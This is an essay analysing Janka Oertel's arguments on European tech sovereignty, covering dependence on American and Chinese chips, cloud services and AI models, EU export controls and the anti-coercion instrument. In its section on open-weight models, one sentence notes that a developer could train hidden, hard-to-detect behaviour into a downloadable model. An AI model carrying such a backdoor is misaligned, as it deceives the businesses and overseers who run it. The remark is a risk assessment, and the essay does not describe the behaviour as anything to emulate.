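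Her hope that the truce would free up attention soon looked too optimistic. In January 2026, days after the H200 rule, Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with new tariffs because they opposed his plans for Greenland. He withdrew the threat within a week, but until then European leaders were discussing how to retaliate against the United States rather than what to do about China.

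### The dependence she has written little about

The chip purchases in the joint statement reflect Europe's dependence on American technology, a weakness Oertel has hardly examined. Besides Nvidia's chips, Europe relies on the three big American cloud companies, which have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to a 2025 estimate from Synergy Research Group. European providers have about 15 per cent. The best publicly available AI models are also American, so a European company often depends on the United States for the model, the data centre and the chips inside it.

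In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let ten EU members buy advanced AI chips more or less freely but limited sales to the other seventeen, including Poland. Trump scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. The rule showed that even a friendly administration was prepared to divide the EU's single market by limiting how many chips some members could buy.

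In 2020 Oertel noted that Berlin's plans for a European cloud were partly meant to reduce reliance on American technology. *Fighting Spirit* mentions distrust of American technology only as something that could push Europeans towards Chinese technology. Neither text examines what Washington could do by withholding chips, cloud services or models.

Oertel's reasoning about Huawei could also apply to American cloud companies, because American law can oblige them to hand over data they store in Europe. The risk is not the same, since these companies can fight such orders in independent courts and the United States is still an ally. But if dual coercion is a fair description, Europe needs a way to judge American suppliers too, and Oertel has not offered one.

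### Deals without Europe

Washington and Beijing began to discuss AI directly in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

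Europe may well benefit if the two powers can warn each other about accidents. But their talks could also settle questions about AI that affect Europe without including it. In *Fighting Spirit*, Oertel had a similar worry about trade. If Washington struck a comprehensive deal that gave American companies better access to the Chinese market, European industry would feel left out and push its governments to negotiate with Beijing too. She thought such a deal unlikely, and nothing announced so far amounts to one.

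Some people think Europe will mostly have to follow Washington, whatever Europeans prefer. Ivan Kanapathy, a former US official who joined Trump's National Security Council in 2025, came close to this view at the 2023 Commission hearing. He expected Europe to keep lagging, and advised that Washington "should not hesitate to employ unilateral and extraterritorial economic tools when necessary". The Dutch case mostly supports him, since the Dutch government tightened its rules several times after Washington had moved first. But other countries can exploit US dependence too, as the United States found when China restricted rare earths.

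Others would rather adjust Europe's diplomacy towards Beijing. In her written statement to the Commission, Oertel describes how Emmanuel Macron tried this in April 2023. He could offer China goodwill, economic cooperation and slightly more rhetorical distance from Washington, and hoped for better market access and help on Ukraine in return. Veerle Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the same hearing that Europeans still expect more from dialogue with Beijing than Americans do.

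In *Fighting Spirit*, Oertel objects that Beijing has offered Europe almost nothing. She mentions only limited investment, mostly in final assembly to get around tariffs, with no transfer of technology. A better offer from Beijing would strengthen the case for Macron's approach. Until then, Europe would lose some of its remaining influence in Washington by moving closer to China and would gain little in return.

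## Whether Europe can take its own path in AI and critical technologies

*Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (ECFR, July 2020), a collection of essays edited by Carla Hobbs, argues that Europe must build digital technology as well as regulate it, since "referees do not win the game", in the words of its summary. This aim is close to what people now call tech sovereignty, the ability to choose, build or replace critical technology without another power's permission.

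Oertel attacked the "persistent myth" that Europe can only choose its masters, in Silicon Valley or in Shenzhen. She pointed out that Europe had 6.1 million software developers, compared with 4.3 million in the United States, and that people and capital could move freely between EU countries. Her chapter is about China, 5G and the pandemic, and the line about referees is not hers. Ulrike Franke wrote the chapter on AI, and Andrés Ortega Klein, writing about Spain, warned that Europe could come to depend on AI models it does not control.

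This now looks too hopeful for AI. Europe had the developers, but frontier models also need enormous amounts of money and computing power. Ortega more tellingly compared the €20 billion a year that the European Commission had planned for AI with the research and development spending of Google's parent company, which was already higher.

### Two futures

Five years later, in *Fighting Spirit*, Oertel describes two paths for Europe. On the first, which she calls fatalist, distrust of American technology helps Chinese AI enter European hospitals and cities, and companies store their data with Alibaba Cloud as readily as with any other provider. American or Chinese groups buy Nokia and Ericsson and leave only small research units in Europe. Europe ends up as "a rule taker, a norm follower, and a technology consumer".

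She admits that this path would make solar and wind farms cheaper and might help Europe reach its climate goals sooner, at least in the short run. She also gives examples of how it could begin. Spain has hired Huawei to store judicial wiretaps, and the German car supplier ZF is working with China's Horizon Robotics on a driver assistance system for the Chinese market.

Distrust of the United States may matter less here than Oertel suggests. Europeans have worried about American cloud companies for years but still rent most of their computing from them. If Chinese AI spreads in Europe, price will probably be the main reason.

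The other path is what Oertel calls full-scale competition, which means trying to win against China economically and technologically and accepting the sacrifices involved.

### How her measures should work

Oertel wants Europe to restrict exports of advanced technology that China can use to strengthen its economy or its army, and to examine joint research more closely. Europe could then extend its lead in optical lenses and lasers "for as long as possible".

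She would also shut Chinese companies out of industries where Europe still has competitive firms or wants them, and European firms would get the orders instead. Her list includes wind energy, grid technology, electric vehicles, telecoms equipment, some machinery and certain medical devices. In effect, Europe would copy the advantage of a protected home market that she and Agatha Kratz described in 2021, although she does not put it that way.

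China's version worked because the market behind the barriers was huge. Europe's market is also large, but it is still divided. Oertel cites Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who says that barriers between EU countries act like a tariff of 64 per cent on industrial equipment and 95 per cent on metals. Europeans could remove these barriers without anyone's help. If they exclude Chinese firms but leave the internal barriers in place, they will mostly get higher prices.

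Her least demanding proposal is about economic intelligence. In ECFR's *Carbon copy* (2025), Oertel suggests that European companies give their own governments copies of the documents they must file with Beijing to buy rare earths. This would need a legal framework for sharing sensitive data, and she recommends a 2024 Japanese law as a model. National authorities would then pool what they learn with allies. It is hard to see a good argument against this, but it would only reveal dependencies for which Beijing already requires a licence, so it would not have warned anyone about Nexperia's cheap car chips.

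Oertel proposes common rules for AI-powered products such as smart devices, electric vehicles and energy infrastructure. Strict cybersecurity criteria would keep Chinese suppliers out, while "eligible non-Chinese companies from around the world" could compete. She would combine these rules with a coalition of market economies that agree on rules for competition and state aid.

*Fighting Spirit* does not mention the EU's anti-coercion instrument, but an October 2025 ECFR article listed among Oertel's work urges the EU to "unleash its anti-coercion shield" and bring Beijing to the negotiating table. The instrument lets the Commission respond with measures such as tariffs, export restrictions or exclusion from public contracts once a qualified majority of member states has found that coercion is taking place, so no single government has a veto.

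Together, these measures would make Europe more independent of China but not self-sufficient. A hospital could still buy an American diagnostic system that runs on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre. By the definition of tech sovereignty above, it would have more choice than on the fatalist path but would still depend on another power's permission.

### What Europe's hold on chipmaking is worth

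Oertel's 2020 chapter contains some of her few direct comments on chips. She named lithography optics as one of the critical positions European companies hold in global supply chains. She also discussed a new American rule that required companies to get a licence before selling Huawei chips made with American technology. She wrote that semiconductors were one of the few choke points China still faced, and that it would have no real alternative on the necessary scale in the short term.

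Oertel was right about the short term, and Huawei's phone business abroad collapsed. But the company has since switched to Chinese-made chips. The American rule set Huawei back several years and gave China a strong reason to replace what it had lost. European restrictions would probably have the same effect.

Europe also has less left to withhold from China than it seems. The Dutch already withhold EUV machines, so they can now threaten to restrict mainly older deep ultraviolet machines and the spare parts and maintenance that keep them running. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists curbs on machinery for making chips and aircraft among ECFR's proposed responses to Chinese export controls. Without maintenance, Chinese factories would lose output, though those with a stock of parts could keep producing for a while.

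If Oertel wants export controls partly because of China's work with Russia's arms industry, Europe can hardly offer to lift them in return for magnets. In *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, an analysis for MERICS, Arcesati argues that Europe should not compromise its export regime and should instead use access to its market to win concessions.

Market access works slowly as leverage. Francesca Ghiretti of RAND Europe notes in a MERICS forum that export controls, unlike tariffs, "bite immediately". A car factory without magnets has to stop, whereas a Chinese carmaker facing a new tariff can cut its prices or sell elsewhere for a time.

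ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* (2026), by Oertel's colleagues Tobias Gehrke and Nina Schmelzer, says that export restrictions hurt a few places very badly, while import restrictions spread the burden across countries and industries. Export restrictions could hit ASML hard, for example, because China accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024. Gehrke and Schmelzer add that Europe would usually need Japan and the United States to join in, unless its technology is truly hard to replace.

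Beijing would almost certainly retaliate. In January 2026 it banned a wide range of mineral and material exports to Japan and put dozens of Japanese companies on sanctions lists over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. If it did the same to Europe, Gehrke and Schmelzer expect that governments might have to choose which weapons to keep producing based on which materials they still had.

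China's bargaining position with Europe will probably improve over time. If Epoch AI's researchers are right, China will not have its own advanced lithography before 2030. In a newer paper on raw materials, Teer finds that European efforts to diversify are not on track to replace Chinese production within the next decade. Europe may therefore lose lithography as its best means of pressure several years before China loses raw materials as a means of pressure on Europe.

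The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2026) concludes that Europe should preserve China's remaining dependencies on it and use its leverage while it can. These goals conflict, because each time Europe uses its leverage, it encourages China to find a substitute. Europe's position in chipmaking is therefore more useful as a threat, to be carried out only in a severe case such as China cutting off all magnet supplies, than as an opening move.

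### Would 27 governments act together?

A European threat only works if Beijing believes it, and so far Europe has given Beijing little reason to. Ruehling writes in a July 2026 brief for the Berlin institute GPPi that Beijing does not think it has much to lose in Europe.

Part of the problem is legal, since each member state decides on its own export licences. Tsang (2026), in *Don't look down*, an ECFR paper on clean technology, finds that European leaders also disagree about the scale and long-term effects of the economic challenge from China, though they broadly agree that it exists. In an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Gehrke describes policymakers and businesses who argue loudly about marginal measures but avoid discussing a systemic response, for fear that even talking about one will provoke Beijing.

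*Lethal weapon* (2025), an ECFR policy alert listed on Oertel's profile, says that China applies enough pressure to make companies comply but not quite enough to unite governments against it. The alert calls on French and German leaders in particular to speak up, since the Commission cannot stand firm without the large member states.

The EU's vote on tariffs for Chinese electric cars in October 2024 shows how hard this could be. Ten governments voted in favour, five voted against, including Germany's, and twelve abstained. The tariffs went ahead because only a qualified majority against them could have stopped the Commission. The anti-coercion instrument, by contrast, needs a qualified majority in favour, which usually means 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population, so the votes of 2024 would not have been enough to use it.

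The procedure is also slow. The Commission can take about four months to examine a case, and the Council then has another eight to ten weeks. Corlin (2026) reports for Euronews that EUISS wants to make the instrument easier to use as part of a strategy to "escalate to de-escalate".

In *The art of the swarm* (2026), Andrew Small, who now runs ECFR's Asia programme, proposes a plan that requires less of governments. The EU would use many of its existing tools at once, with each measure too small to justify retaliation. If Beijing retaliated anyway, the EU would have better political and legal grounds for stronger steps. Beijing might well respond to the measures' combined effect. But the plan seems more likely to happen than Oertel's "immediate and radical policy shift" because it does not depend on a single dramatic vote.

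### What the EU has done since December 2025

The EU has moved towards several of Oertel's measures since she published *Fighting Spirit*, but few of the new steps are binding.

The closest match is the revised Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026. It could allow the EU to limit or exclude Chinese vendors in many connected sectors, well beyond 5G. The Industrial Accelerator Act would attach conditions to public contracts, which could steer demand towards European suppliers. Both were still proposals when Gehrke and Schmelzer discussed them in 2026, and neither can take effect until the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

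The EU has slowed down on AI-powered products. Its AI Act, already law, sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, but these apply regardless of the supplier's origin. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In October 2025 the Commission announced RESourceEU, an initiative for joint purchasing, stockpiling and new supply partnerships in raw materials. An action plan followed in December. RESourceEU is a programme rather than a law, so its effect depends on funding and on how many companies take part. The anti-coercion instrument has been in force since December 2023, but the EU had not used it when EUISS called for reform in March 2026.

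Europe's coalition-building has gone better than Oertel hoped. In November 2025 she wrote that even a partial trade deal between the EU and India by early 2026 would be a huge boost. In January the two sides concluded negotiations on a full agreement, after about 20 years. Such a deal still needs ratification before companies benefit.

Europe has made less progress on her other two demands. National governments still control export licensing, and nobody has come close to removing the internal barriers that Draghi complains about. The failure to remove those barriers is particularly disappointing because China could not retaliate against their removal.

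### Munich's Industrial AI Cloud

A data centre in Munich shows that Europe can reduce its dependence on American cloud providers while still relying on American chips. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced the €1 billion Industrial AI Cloud in November 2025, and it opened in early 2026. It uses nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips and lets German manufacturers and public bodies train and run AI without renting from an American cloud provider.

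Deutsche Telekom operates the project's machines in Germany, which makes it harder for American authorities to demand customers' data, though perhaps not impossible, since Telekom also controls T-Mobile US. Customers can also keep working if an American cloud company raises its prices or withdraws a service.

But Washington could stop Nvidia from selling the next generation of chips, and the current ones will be outdated in a few years. Telekom could switch to another American supplier such as AMD, but the most obvious supplier outside the United States is Huawei, which would hardly pass Oertel's security criteria. The cloud would presumably pass, because Nvidia is not Chinese. In this case, her plan would make Europe more dependent on the United States.

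The Munich project is also small. Its 10,000 chips amount to less than a day of Nvidia's production, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's 2026 output.

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, goes further than Oertel by calling for the EU to reduce its dependence on both China and the United States in critical areas, and to agree in advance on when to use the anti-coercion instrument. Oertel warns of coercion by both powers, but nearly all of her remedies address China.

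### European models and Chinese competition

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's leading AI company and its best-known model developer. ASML, Europe's strongest chip company, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. In late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, as The Next Web reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers.

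Europe can therefore build large models, but the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adapt, and American companies already use them widely. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash as examples and warns that removing the models later would take years. European companies have the same reasons to use these models and probably face fewer political objections.

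*Fighting Spirit* does not discuss open-weight models, which fit poorly into Oertel's account of dependence. Huawei can update a mobile network remotely, but a company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Munich does not have to send any data to China, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. The developer could still train hidden behaviour into the model that is difficult to detect, and customers may come to rely on future versions that the developer no longer gives away. These risks are smaller than a halt in magnet exports and would develop more slowly.

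### The case for a middle course

Critics of full-scale competition can argue from Oertel's own idea of dual coercion. If she is right about it, Europe is safer when it can buy from both powers. A company that can switch between an American and a Chinese model is harder to blackmail than one limited to the American model. Oertel would remove the Chinese option in some areas where Europe has no strong alternative of its own, which would also invite retaliation.

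Several people have argued for something like this. According to IP Quarterly, the scholar Amitav Acharya expects countries to avoid taking sides and choose between coalitions, as people choose films in a multiplex. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Beijing in January 2026 in search of new markets. MERICS (2024) more cautiously advises coexistence with China but insists that this "does not imply accepting dependence". It recommends continuing to de-risk and reducing the cost through partnerships, including with countries in the Global South.

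ECFR's *Band of brothers* (2026), which appears on Oertel's profile and may have co-authors, responds directly to Carney. A government may be acting sensibly when it lets a Chinese company win one wind contract or accepts one assembly plant, but when many governments do so, the remaining suppliers lose the scale they need to survive, and countries that wanted a second supplier are left with only the Chinese one. The article also expresses doubt that China has much to offer, describing a bargain in which rich countries share their technology and China buys their farm goods, seafood and minerals.

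This reply is convincing for wind turbines, batteries and telecoms equipment, where factories that close rarely reopen. It is less convincing for AI models, because American companies are in no danger of disappearing and a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides. Mistral has the most to fear, because it has to compete with Chinese models that anyone can download. Europe could allow Chinese open-weight models for ordinary business use on European-run servers, and keep them out of hospitals, power grids and government. Oertel has not proposed this, but it would fit her idea of judging AI products by security criteria, provided the criteria depend on the risk of the use as well as the supplier's country of origin.
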